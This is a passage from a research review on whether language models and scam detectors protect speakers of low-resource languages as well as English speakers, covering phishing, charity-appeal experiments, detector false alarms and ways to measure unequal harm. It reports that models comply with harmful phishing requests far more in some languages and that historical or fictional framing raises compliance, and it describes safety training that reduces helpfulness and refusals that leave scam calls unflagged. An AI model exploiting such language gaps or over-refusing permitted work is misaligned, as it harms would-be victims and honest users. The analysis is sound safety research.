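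Both arguments can be right, because the first concerns the level of risk and the second concerns how much it has risen. In an invented example, language models raise the share of people who click on phishing emails from 5% to 6% in English and from 1% to 3% in a small language. English speakers are still twice as likely to click, but the rate in the small language has tripled. Click rates also don't measure any growth in the number of messages. Scammers who once ignored a small language might start using it when writing in it costs almost nothing.

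Fluency helps a scammer only if readers judge messages by their wording. The American workers in Francia and colleagues' study also looked at what the email asked for, whether it fitted their job and whether it came through the usual channel. Better grammar doesn't help the scammer with any of these. And if a bank normally writes to its customers in English, a polished Hausa email in its name may look stranger than an English one.

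The scammers in Gressel and colleagues' study evidently found models useful for polishing messages, but that doesn't show how much the better wording helped. The evidence about detection software is more direct. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) reworded 189 English phishing emails in more professional, grammatical language without changing what they asked for. Claude Sonnet 4 missed one of the original emails and 24 of the reworded ones (12.7%), while GPT-4o missed none of the originals and 8 of the reworded ones (4.2%). Clumsy wording had therefore helped these two models detect the phishing. Grok-3 missed none in either version, but it also flagged about a quarter of legitimate English emails in another of the team's tests, so its perfect score partly reflects a tendency to over-flag.

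People may rely on wording more or less than these models do. Researchers could test this by showing native speakers of several languages the same scam in a clumsy translation, a version written by a model and a version written by a native writer.

### Charity appeals in English and Spanish

Biswas and colleagues varied the language within a charity setting. In their first experiment, people in writing-related jobs, such as teachers, journalists and translators, wrote advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund (WWF). Each advertisement had to contain at least 70 words, and the writers of the most persuasive ones earned bonuses of up to £10.

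Thirty-two bilingual writers used an AI writing assistant to write one advertisement in English and one in Spanish, with half starting in each language. Another 32 each wrote one advertisement without AI, 16 in English and 16 in Spanish. (The paper gives the total as 48 writers, but the four groups of 16 and the 96 advertisements imply 64.) The assistant ran on Llama 3.1 8B, which did much better in English than in Spanish on tests of instruction following and persuasive language, but paraphrased equally well in both.

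In the second experiment, 720 people living in the United States each read one text and divided £1.50 between themselves and WWF. Native English speakers read English texts and native Spanish speakers read Spanish ones. There were nine groups of 80 readers:

| Text | English readers | Spanish readers |
|---|---|---|
| WWF's own mission statement | 80 | None |
| Written by people without AI | 80 | 80 |
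| Written with AI, as the writer's first advertisement | 80 | 80 |
| Written with AI, as the writer's second advertisement | 80 | 80 |
| Written by the model alone | 80 | 80 |

Of the 720 readers, 568 gave something, and the average gift across all 720 was 72 pence. Average gifts did not differ significantly between the groups. The model's Spanish advertisements did about as well as those written by Spanish speakers, so its weaker Spanish had no visible effect on fundraising.

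But the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. WWF's plain mission statement did about as well as advertisements whose writers were competing for bonuses, which suggests that readers had largely made up their minds about WWF before they read anything. Gifts also varied a lot. Judging by the paper's comparison of men and women, the standard deviation was about 54 pence, so the margin of error for the difference between two groups was about 17 pence, nearly a quarter of the average gift. The advantage that Caffier and colleagues found for AI-written appeals would be only 2 to 4 pence here, well within that margin.

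One difference was statistically significant. Of those who read English advertisements written without AI, 31% (25 people) gave nothing, compared with 16% (13 people) of those who read the mission statement. With nine groups to compare, a difference of this size could be due to chance.

The experiment also can't isolate the effect of language, because different people read the English and Spanish texts and there was no Spanish mission statement as a baseline. So Biswas and colleagues mostly compare texts within each language. Their results bear on whether AI-written appeals work as well as human ones in each language, but not on whether Spanish appeals work as well as English ones.

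A phishing email in Spanish could have a different result from a WWF appeal, because someone who already trusts WWF may overlook an awkward sentence that would make them delete a message from an unknown sender.

Spanish speakers may also react differently when they suspect that a machine wrote an appeal. Readers couldn't tell who had written the text. Of those who read human-written texts, 57% thought a model had written them, compared with 58% of those who read model-written texts. But Spanish-speaking women who thought a model had written the appeal gave 73 pence on average, while those who thought a person had written it gave 94 pence. In the first group, 23% gave nothing, compared with 6% in the second. English speakers showed no such pattern.

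This is weak evidence that suspicion of AI reduces donations. Readers decided how much to give before they were asked who wrote the text, so those who gave nothing may have said it was AI-written to justify their choice. The effect was also strong in only one of four groups defined by language and gender, and one strong result among several groups can occur by chance.

The study mainly examined the writers. Those who started in English used the assistant's drafting tool 28 times for their English advertisements, while those who had already used it in Spanish used it only 10 times for theirs. Biswas and colleagues conclude that people who are disappointed with a model in one language wrongly dismiss it in another. That is plausible, but the writers who started in English also used the tool more than the other group in Spanish. A few enthusiasts among those 16 writers could have produced both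 results.

If the conclusion is right, a bilingual person who gets poor scam warnings in Bangla might start ignoring good ones in English.

### Trusting a confident answer

Someone who asks a chatbot whether a message is genuine must decide how much to trust the reply. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) used general knowledge questions to study how this trust varies between languages in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*.

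The study first measured how often models are wrong when they sound certain. Three models answered 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and began each answer with a phrase such as "I think" or "I'm 100% sure". Then bilingual speakers of French, German and Japanese, 45 for each language, did a trivia task, half of it in English. For each hard geography question, they saw only the opening words of a model's answer and chose whether to rely on that answer or look it up themselves.

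Rathi and colleagues multiplied the two results to estimate how often a person would accept a wrong answer that sounds certain:

risk = share of confident answers people rely on × share of confident answers that are wrong

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on a confident answer | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o's confident answer was wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
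| Risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The risk was higher in French than in English even though people trusted the French answers less, because GPT-4o made more confident mistakes in French. In Japanese, people trusted the answers more and the model was also wrong more often. For the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, the risk was about 25% in English and 55% in Japanese.

Cautious wording also gave Japanese speakers less protection. GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese, where 59% of the phrases it used to show how certain it was expressed weak certainty. But the same people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedging is normal in Japanese and listeners learn less from it.

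This could make Japanese speakers either more or less vulnerable to scams than English speakers. "I think this message is genuine" might reassure them more, but "I think this is a scam" might also deter them more. The trivia task can't show which effect would be larger, because its participants couldn't lose money and had no reason to suspect deception.

Multiplying the two rates also assumes that people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones. This assumption is reasonable when they see only the opening words, but people who can read the whole answer will catch some mistakes. The study covers only languages with plenty of training text. In Yoruba or Lao, models would probably be wrong more often, but speakers might have learned to trust them less.

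### False alarms in Bangla, Chinese and Hindi

Hasan and colleagues tested whether models could detect phishing in languages other than English. They translated English emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. After they discarded emails without usable text, 170 honest emails and 9 phishing emails remained in each language. The table shows the share of honest emails that each model wrongly labeled as phishing.

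| Model | English | Bangla | Chinese | Hindi | Average outside English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 12.9% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 30.6% | 17.1% | 24.7% | 24.1% |
| Grok-3 | 24.1% | 44.1% | 44.7% | 41.2% | 43.3% |

Claude wrongly flagged 4 honest emails in English and 52 in Bangla, a difference far too large to be chance. It was the best of the three models in English, but GPT-4o was better in every other language, so a company that chose its filter on English results would have picked a worse one for Bangla speakers. GPT-4o wrongly flagged only five to seven more honest emails in each of the other languages than in English. Chance could explain that increase, so the paper's claim that all three models have fundamental multilingual limitations is too strong for GPT-4o.

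False alarms make a filter much less useful when most email is honest. The share of warnings that are correct is

d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

where d is the share of phishing emails the model catches, f is the share of honest emails it flags and p is the share of all emails that are phishing. In this test, p was 5%. Claude gave 12 warnings in English, of which 8 were correct, and 61 in Bangla, of which 9 were correct. If only 0.5% of emails were phishing, about one warning in 6 would be correct in English and one in 60 in Bangla. Most people would stop reading the Bangla warnings.

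Nine phishing emails are too few to show whether the models detect phishing equally well in every language. Each model caught eight or nine of them every time, but a model that catches all nine could have a true detection rate as low as 66%, and one with a true rate of 75% would still catch at least eight about 30% of the time. Nine emails also can't represent the variety of phishing, so the test doesn't show whether a model would recognise, say, a fake message from a Bangladeshi mobile payment service.

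Translation may have caused many of the false alarms. An honest English email can sound awkward in Bangla translation, and it may mention companies or customs that would look odd in a Bangla speaker's inbox. Two of the three sets of instructions that Hasan and colleagues gave the models listed grammatical errors as a sign of phishing, so the models may have mistaken bad translation for phishing. Testing them on emails that Bangla speakers wrote in Bangla would show whether translation was the cause.

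If the models do rely on awkward wording, they will miss more scams as scammers' writing improves, as Claude did with the reworded English emails. They will also flag honest people who write awkwardly, including many who are writing in a second language.

### Scam calls in Turkish

Models did far better on material originally in the language of the test. Eren, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams*, collected recordings of 50 scam calls and 50 harmless calls in Turkish from YouTube. The scams included fake bank calls and calls about unpaid bills or prizes. Seven models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba judged each call in three forms: the recording, an automatic transcript and a transcript corrected by a fluent speaker.

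Every model caught at least 48 of the 50 scams and raised no false alarms, whether or not the transcripts had been corrected. Mistakes in speech recognition therefore don't seem to be a serious obstacle in Turkish, at least on these recordings.

The models did slightly worse when given the audio recordings. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did worst, missing 6 of the 50 scams, while GPT-4o still made no mistakes. Most of the extra misses were refusals, which Eren and colleagues counted as missed scams. Some models refused to process calls that contained swearing, extortion or someone pretending to be the police. Real scammers use all of these, so a safety rule against abusive content can leave a victim without a warning when the caller is most threatening.

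The high scores don't show that detection works as well in Turkish as in English, because there were no English calls for comparison. The test was probably also easier than real life, because the people who uploaded the scam calls had already recognised them as scams, so subtle ones that fooled everybody would be missing. Eren and colleagues acknowledge that differences in sound quality and labelling between uploads may have influenced the results. And because the test had only 50 harmless calls, a model that raised no false alarms could still wrongly flag up to 7% of such calls in the long run, which would be annoying on a phone that checked every call.

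Eren and colleagues call Turkish a low-resource language, but it has much more text than many languages with that label. Ifebi and colleagues place it a tier above Yoruba and Zulu. Success in Turkish is therefore weak evidence of success in languages with less text.

### Which languages do Google's scam warnings cover?

A good detector helps only the people whose phones use it. Google builds scam warnings into some Android phones and into Google Messages, its texting app. PhoneArena reported that Google first launched the text message warnings in English in the US, the UK and Canada. Google has since added more languages and countries. *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates* (Sharma, 2026) described the latest expansion in December.

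| Type of warning | Coverage that Google has announced |
|---|---|
| Text messages in Google Messages | More than 20 countries by February 2026, in languages including English, Arabic, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish; India and Japan joining in December |
| Calls on Google's Pixel phones | 15 countries |
| Calls on some Samsung phones | US, Canada, India and Japan |
| Notifications from other chat apps on Pixel phones | English only, as of March 2026 |
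| Voicemail | Additions in December: English and Hindi in India, French in Canada, and versions for Japan, Germany, France, Spain and Italy |

The figures for text messages come from Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* and *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android*. The second is also the source for most of the other entries. The English-only limit for chat apps comes from Google's help page *Protect yourself with spam & scam detection on your Pixel phone*. This limit affects many conversations because the feature covers apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Android Authority.

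Google's scam call warnings are available in 15 countries, none of them in Africa. *Use Scam Detection*, a Google help page from May 2026, listed the US, Canada, Mexico, Australia, India, Japan and six countries in Western Europe, and Google later added Singapore, Indonesia and Poland. The warnings work only if the phone is in one of these countries and has a SIM card from one of them. A Swahili speaker in Kenya or a Bangla speaker in Bangladesh therefore doesn't get them, whichever languages the model can process.

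A country on the list may not have all its languages covered either. Google names English and Hindi for voicemail in India but doesn't specify which Indian languages the call warnings work in, so it is unclear whether they would help someone who gets a scam call in Tamil.

Access to scam warnings also depends on the phone. Outside the US, the call warnings on Pixel phones require a Pixel 9 or later, and the user has to switch them on. In February, Google added stronger text message warnings designed to catch slow scams such as romance baiting, but only on recent high-end phones in the US, Canada and the UK. Gressel and colleagues found that ordinary safety filters completely missed the friendly phase of such scams, so people elsewhere may lack the kind of warning they most need.

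Google has some reason to add languages slowly, because people would soon turn off a detector that raised false alarms as often as Claude did in Hasan and colleagues' Bangla test. But neither of Google's two announcements gives detection or false alarm rates by language. Outsiders therefore can't tell how well the warnings work in the languages already covered, or whether Google left out other languages because of poor test results or low priority.

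Some protections work the same way in every language because they don't depend on what the caller says. During a call with someone who isn't in the user's contacts, Android stops the user from turning off its malware scanner or switching on accessibility controls, which scammers can use to take over a phone. The December update also blocks access to developer options during such calls. These restrictions don't stop a victim from sending money.

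## How would unequal harm to speakers of low-resource languages be measured?

To measure unequal harm, researchers have to follow a scam from the criminal's request to a model through to the victim's loss, and decide what would count as unequal before they see the results. Google's scam warnings leave out many languages, and several open models refuse far fewer harmful requests outside English, but these gaps don't show by themselves that speakers of those languages lose more to fraud. They may, for example, receive fewer scams or have smaller savings.

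### Disparate impact

A practice has a disparate impact if it treats everyone the same on its face but harms one group more than another. The idea comes from American employment law. In 1971 the Supreme Court decided a case about a power company that required a high school diploma and certain test scores without showing that either was related to the work. The Court held that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans practices that are "fair in form but discriminatory in operation" (*Griggs v. Duke Power Company*, Teaching American History). An employer can defend such a practice by showing that the business needs it.

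The test doesn't depend on intent, so it suits language models well. A developer that does most of its safety training in English and gives everyone the same model may protect Hausa speakers badly without meaning to. The developer could offer a kind of necessity defence, that safety data in Hausa is too scarce. That defence is weaker now that Neuwinger and colleagues have built training data in dozens of languages from English requests, although Hausa was not one of them.

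The legal claim probably doesn't cover what a commercial chatbot refuses to write, because Title VII of the Act covers employment and Title VI covers programmes that receive federal money. Title VI bans discrimination by national origin, which often goes with language. But the Department of Justice dropped its Title VI rules against unintended discriminatory effects in December 2025, according to *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* (National Law Review, 2026). The Education Department followed in July 2026, according to *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules* (Walsh and Sawchuk, 2026). Title VII's provisions on disparate impact remain law, and private plaintiffs can still sue under them. *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (Duane Morris, 2026) makes this point about a related change.

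### Differences and ratios

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies generally see evidence of adverse impact when one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, give the example of a benefit that goes to 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. The ratio is 67/90, or 74%, which is below the threshold. A large disparity may still mean little when the numbers are small, and a smaller one may matter if it is statistically and practically significant.

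The ratio between two languages depends on whether it compares refusals or failures to refuse. Suppose a model refuses 99% of phishing requests in English and 95% in language L. The ratio of refusal rates is 96%, which easily passes the four-fifths rule. But the model answers 1% of requests in English and 5% in L, so it helps five times as often in L. The difference is 4 percentage points either way, though it has the weakness of treating a rise from 1% to 5% the same as a rise from 41% to 45%. The difference is better for counting extra harmful answers (40 more per 1,000 requests in both cases), while the ratio of harmful answers shows how much worse off one group is relative to another. Publishing the original rates lets readers calculate both.

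It is easy to mix the two up. *LSR* tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in English and four West African languages, and defined its main measure as a ratio:

lost refusals = 1 − (refusal rate in the other language / refusal rate in English)

The model refused about 90% of the English requests and 35% of those in Igala, a language with about 2 million speakers. The paper's formula gives 1 − 35/90, or 0.61, but the published value is 0.55, which is the difference between the two rates (0.90 − 0.35). The published values for Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa also match the difference rather than the formula. This mistake makes the loss look slightly smaller than it is under the paper's definition.

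### From a refusal gap to expected harm

A refusal rate describes one step in a scam. For scams that a model helps to write, the expected loss per person per year is roughly

H = a × h × m × c × l × (1 − r)

The table explains each factor and gives invented values for English speakers and speakers of L.

| Factor | English | Language L | L divided by English |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: attempts per year to have a model write a scam aimed at this person | 20 | 4 | 0.2 |
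| h: chance that the model helps | 10% | 35% | 3.5 |
| m: chance that filters and warnings miss the message | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |
| c: chance that the person does what the message asks | 2% | 2% | 1 |
| l: money lost | $1,000 | $400 | 0.4 |
| 1 − r: share of the loss that the person never recovers | 60% | 90% | 1.5 |
| H: expected loss | $4.80 | $5.04 | 1.05 |

The model is 3.5 times as likely to help in L, yet the expected loss is only 5% higher, mainly because criminals rarely target L speakers. If they made 20 attempts a year in L, as they do in English, the expected loss would rise to $25.20, more than five times the English figure. That could well happen if models make it easy to write in small languages. The factors therefore aren't independent, and a low value of *a* today is weak evidence that losses will stay low.

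Dollar amounts also understate some losses. A $400 loss could be a month's income for one family and a minor annoyance for another, so a study should report losses as a share of income too.

Retrying shrinks the advantage of a higher refusal rate. If each try is independent, a criminal who asks three times gets help 27% of the time in English (1 − 0.9³) and 73% of the time in L (1 − 0.65³), so the ratio between the two languages falls from 3.5 to 2.7. After ten tries, the chances are 65% and 99%. Refusals also don't stop a criminal from writing the message without a model.

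Researchers have concentrated on *h* partly because it is the easiest factor to measure, since it requires a model and a set of requests but no human subjects. Ivanova's compliance rates in English and Tajik, for example, estimate *h* for harmful requests in general, not for scams. Tests of detectors and the coverage of scam warnings give some idea of *m*. Estimating *c* requires experiments on people.

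To measure financial losses, researchers need records from banks or complaint centres. Heiding and Lermen cite FBI figures showing that more than 147,000 Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, or about $33,000 each. Comparing languages would require similar figures for each language, but these could easily mislead. If speakers of a low-resource language can only complain through an English form, fewer of them will, and their losses will look smaller than they are.

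Recovery includes stopping a payment before the money has gone. An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's study said he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the transaction. A community that mostly uses cash transfers or payment services without such checks would lose more money even if its members received the same messages and reacted the same way.

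The choice of L also matters. Tajik and Bashkir are in the same class on Joshi and colleagues' scale, and the model in Ivanova's study rarely refused harmful requests in either. But Tajik has 8.4 million native speakers and Bashkir has 1.1 million, so the same loss per person would total nearly eight times as much among Tajik speakers. Yoruba is one class higher but has 47 million. A researcher might therefore choose Bashkir to find the weakest protection, or Yoruba to reduce the most harm.

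Speakers of a low-resource language may also receive scams in another language. Ivanova cites research describing Belarusian as a minority language in practice even within Belarus, because people use so much Russian in daily life, school and the media. Testing a model only in Belarusian could miss most of the fraud that Belarusian speakers encounter. Researchers should therefore survey which languages people receive messages and scams in before they test the model.

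### The same requests in two languages and two settings

To test whether a language gap found in charity appeals also appears in phishing, researchers need charity and phishing versions of the same requests, each in English and a low-resource language. Every fraudulent request also needs an honest counterpart that differs only in its stated purpose, which makes eight groups of requests.

Native speakers should write the test requests, because translation can change how harmful or natural a request sounds. But native writing can also introduce differences. LSR uses natively written requests, and its English ones are blunt, while many in the other languages present the same aim as history, fiction or local custom. LSR argues that a safe model should refuse both, which is a reasonable standard. However, comparing them mixes the effect of language with that of framing, and the paper reports that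 such framing increased compliance in English too. The scoring may further widen the measured gap between languages, because it searched for mostly English refusal phrases and could count a refusal in Yoruba as compliance.

Writers in both languages could avoid this by working from a shared brief that fixes the sender, the sum, the action requested and how openly the user admits the fraud. Each community could supply half of the briefs, so that the L requests aren't all adapted from American scams.

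Suppose the study then finds these invented rates of harmful compliance, meaning the share of fraudulent requests for which the model writes usable text:

| | English | Language L | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity appeal | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Phishing | 10% | 35% | 25 points |

The language gap is 15 points larger for phishing than for charity appeals, so testing only charity appeals would show a modest gap and underestimate the one for phishing by more than half. In English, the model is much safer with phishing than with charity appeals, but in L it is only slightly safer, a difference that English-only tests would miss.

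Each of the four rates has a random error, and all four errors affect the 15-point figure. With n requests per cell, its standard error is

√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + p₃(1 − p₃) + p₄(1 − p₄)] / n)

With 200 requests per cell, the standard error is √(0.7675 / 200), or about 6.2 points. The 95% interval (1.96 standard errors each way) runs from about 3 to 27 points, so the difference is probably real but could be very small or very large. The estimate of the phishing gap alone is more precise, at 17 to 33 points, because it involves only two rates.

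If the true difference were 15 points, a study of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about two times in three. Raising that chance to 80% would take around 270 requests per cell. These calculations treat the requests as independent. The interval would be wider if researchers produced the 200 requests by varying 20 templates, and could be somewhat narrower if they matched each English request with one in L.

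Whether the gap between languages is larger for charity or for phishing can depend on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. In the example, both measures show a larger gap for phishing, where the model helps 3.5 times as often in L, compared with 1.3 times for charity. But if the phishing rates were 2% and 8%, the phishing gap would be smaller than the charity gap in percentage points (6 against 10) and larger as a ratio (4 against 1.3). Researchers should choose the main measure before collecting data so that they can't pick whichever one supports their theory.

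Refusal rates on honest requests help explain a gap between languages. Suppose the model refuses 90% of phishing requests and 40% of honest bank notices in English, but 65% and 15% in L. The difference is 50 points in both languages, so by that measure the model distinguishes fraudulent requests from honest ones equally well in both and is just more cautious in English. More caution in L would stop more phishing but also turn away more real banks.

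### What safety training costs honest users

Counting refusals can miss part of the cost to honest users, because a model may answer but leave out something useful. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured this cost by comparing four models with versions of the same models from which the safety behaviour had gone. Another model, GPT-5-mini, read both answers to a harmless question and chose the more helpful. The cost in a language is the share of questions for which it preferred the version without the safety behaviour, and the extra cost is the difference from English:

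extra cost in L = cost in L − cost in English

If the judge preferred the less guarded version 40% of the time in English and 55% in Korean, the extra harm to Korean speakers would be 15 percentage points. Comparing two versions of one model separates the effect of safety training from the model's general weakness in a language, which a direct comparison between Korean and English answers can't do.

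Yoon and colleagues took 100 questions from each of three collections and translated them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. The questions sounded dangerous but were safe, such as one about killing a computer process. Safety training reduced models' usefulness more in most of these languages than in English, and in many it also gave less protection. Yoon and colleagues call this combination a double penalty. In Chinese, most models gained about as much protection as in English but still lost more usefulness.

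In some languages, Qwen3-32B's safety behaviour did little harm to honest users but also provided little protection, because it often didn't activate. A study that measured only the harm to honest users would have ranked those languages among the best served.

In two of the three collections, refusals explained little of the loss. When both versions answered, the judge usually based its preference on practical detail and coverage. An honest charity working in L might therefore get a less detailed fundraising letter than one working in English, even if the model never refused. This is only an inference, since the questions didn't cover fundraising and none of the five languages is in the three lowest classes of Joshi and colleagues' scale. The judge may also be better at recognising a detailed answer in some languages than in others.

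### When is the worst language really worse?

A researcher who chooses one language in advance can simply calculate its difference from English. Comparing many languages and singling out the worst is riskier, because some language will always come last. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, October 2026) proposes a protocol for this problem. The protocol is for systems that detect harmful messages, but most of it would also work for tests of refusal.

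The protocol requires native speakers to write or check the cases. For each language, researchers report how often the system flags harmless messages and how often it misses harmful ones. Each harmful case has a harmless counterpart that shares as much of its wording as possible. Some harmful cases contain no suspicious words, so a system can't pass just by searching for them. Some cases mix languages or use another script, as people do in ordinary messages. Researchers state who labelled the data, keep it out of training and replace it regularly.

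Each error rate comes with a Wilson interval, which behaves better than the usual "plus or minus" formula when errors are rare or samples are small:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If a system makes no errors in 100 cases, the usual formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the system were certain to be perfect. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%.

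The main figure is the gap between the languages with the lowest and highest error rates. Sabadin and colleagues simulated how large this gap would be, in percentage points, if every language had the same true error rate of 10%:

| Languages compared | 50 cases each | 100 cases each | 200 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
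| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

If a system served ten languages equally well and each was tested on 100 cases, chance alone would produce an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst results. A newspaper could report that the system fails twice as often in one language as in another, even though a different language might come last if the test were repeated.

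A permutation test shows whether the observed gap between languages is larger than expected by chance. Researchers pool the results from all languages and randomly reassign them, keeping the number of cases per language the same. They calculate the gap and repeat the process thousands of times. The average gap across these shuffles is the gap to expect if language made no difference, and the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the observed one is the p-value.

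A more familiar method, the bootstrap, resamples the cases within each language to put an interval around the gap between the highest and lowest rates, but it works badly here. Sabadin and colleagues found that when the true gap was zero, the 95% interval never included zero, because the gap it estimates can't be negative. When the true gap was 10 points, the interval included it only 64% to 76% of the time.

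The same reasoning applies to LSR, which had 14 requests per language. If all five languages shared its average refusal rate, a rough calculation suggests that chance alone would produce an average gap of about 31 points between the highest and lowest rates. The observed gap was 55 points, so the difference between English and the rest is probably more than noise, though the disguised requests may explain part of it. Among the four West African languages, the gap was only 20 points, less than the 27 that chance would produce on average. The paper links the order of these four languages to the amount of text available in each, but 14 requests per language are too few to establish an order.

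When the usual error rate is 10%, a test needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting one language whose error rate is 10 points higher, and about 800 to detect a 5-point difference. These numbers hardly change whether the test includes 5, 10 or 20 languages, but every comparison needs its own set of cases. A test of ten languages with charity and phishing messages, each in honest and fraudulent versions, would need 8,000 cases to detect 10-point differences and 32,000 to detect 5-point ones. Finding native speakers to write each language's share is hard in Swahili and harder in Igala.

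Another weakness of the gap as a headline figure is that a developer could close it by making the system worse in English. Sabadin and colleagues reduce this risk by also reporting the error rate for the worst-served language, with its own interval.

### Five detectors in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues tried the protocol on two public collections of hate speech tests. They used hateful statements that contain no slurs or insults, and harmless statements that resemble hate, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it. The five systems were a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three guard models. The table gives results for the two larger guard models in four of the eleven languages.

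| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both models missed far more hate in Hindi than in English, but they also flagged the fewest harmless statements in Hindi, so a report on false alarms alone would make Hindi speakers look the best treated. The word list flagged no Hindi statements, harmless or hateful, because its Hindi entries were in a different script.

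PolyGuard flagged more harmless statements in Arabic than in any other language, and it missed more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi. Arabic speakers would therefore get more wrongful blocking and less protection from the same system.

Error rates depend on how cautious a system is, so Sabadin and colleagues also measured how well each system ranks hateful statements above harmless ones. This score, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful statement ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. They compared each system with native speakers who had labelled the same statements. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than the native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the native speakers had labelled 55% of the harmless statements as hateful, which made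 the standard unusually low.

The 8B version of Qwen3Guard performed better on average than the small version, but its performance was more unequal across languages. The average AUC in nine languages rose from 0.65 to 0.81, while AUC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi.

The permutation test checked whether the gaps between languages were larger than chance would produce. For Qwen3Guard 8B, the gap in missed hate was 68.6 points, compared with about 23.5 expected by chance. Its gap in false alarms was 11.2 points, slightly below the 11.6 expected, so there is no good evidence that it wrongly flags some languages more than others. The expected gap for missed hate is so large because the roughly 140 hateful statements in each language came from only about 20 templates. Writing more templates would improve precision more than adding variations of the existing ones.

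These results are good evidence that the protocol detects differences that an average hides, but much weaker evidence about fraud. Hate speech and scams are harmful for different reasons, none of the eleven languages is low-resource, and the guard models are mainly meant to check requests to chatbots rather than moderate hate speech. The test statements also differed between languages, so some languages may simply have had harder ones.

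Sabadin founded and runs Tuteliq, which makes systems for detecting harmful behaviour in online conversations. Harding is its chief scientific officer and Kingston its senior adviser. They disclose this and tested none of the company's products, but they have an interest in the paper's wider argument that detectors should look for behaviour instead of words. They argue that acts such as demanding payment or secrecy recur in every language, so a system that recognises them should work more evenly across languages. The paper doesn't test that claim. Sabadin and colleagues say no public dataset in any language contains the necessary pairs for scams.

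Such pairs would be harder to build than those for hate speech, because an honest plea for money and a fraudulent one can be identical. To tell them apart, the test has to include who sent the message and what came before it. The detector then needs access to more of people's private conversations, which is a real drawback for the community it is meant to protect.

### Phishing tests on people

Only an experiment on people can show whether speakers of a low-resource language are more likely to fall for a message. Such an experiment conflicts with informed consent, because people who know that a phishing test is coming will look out for it.

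Heiding and Lermen dealt with this by telling the older volunteers that theirs was a study on emails. An ethics board approved it, and several participants said they appreciated the lesson. This is a reasonable compromise, but the paper mentions an explanation only for people who clicked. Those who didn't click could have gone on worrying about the message or told their friends about it, so researchers should explain the study to them too once it ends.

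The consent form can also distort a comparison between languages. If it makes everyone a little more careful, both click rates fall, but the gap between them may remain. If it alarms L speakers more, perhaps because few of them have joined a study before or because the form comes from a foreign university, they will look less vulnerable than they are. Researchers could check this by having a separate group in each language read the form and say what they expect.

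The required sample size is a practical obstacle. If 11% of English speakers click, as in Heiding and Lermen's study, detecting a rate of 16% among L speakers would take about 730 people in each group. In a small community, that means deceiving a noticeable share of the population. Messages that imitate the only bank or charity working in L could also make people distrust real messages. Using an invented organisation would avoid some of that damage but be less realistic. Showing people messages openly and asking what they would do, as Francia and colleagues did, is less intrusive but measures intentions rather than clicks.

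The debriefing also has to work in L, because a page of written English would leave some participants believing they had really lost their data. Reviewers from the community are better placed than a distant ethics board to notice this problem and to judge which institutions a test shouldn't imitate. They should see the messages before the study starts.

### Who owns the test data, and who sees it?

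The test messages that community members write are also valuable because a company could use them to train its models. Training on them might improve protection in L, but it would spoil the test. Sabadin and colleagues recommend shared test sets that belong to the communities and that no single vendor controls, but they don't describe how ownership would work. At a minimum, someone would have to decide who may use the data, for what, and how to pay the people who wrote it.

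Outside review would also improve quality. The requests in LSR come from one researcher's knowledge of four languages and their customs, and the paper lists review by native speakers as a needed improvement. A community panel could catch a request that sounds foreign or a label that outsiders got wrong. Panel members could also disagree, since one group's ordinary fundraising may look like pressure to another, and the dataset should record such disagreements instead of settling them by majority vote.

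Publishing a table of refusal rates by language risks showing criminals where a model is weakest. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) acknowledges this risk in its ethics statement and therefore reports combined results without usable examples. LSR, by contrast, makes its requests public, so other researchers can repeat the test and check the scoring.

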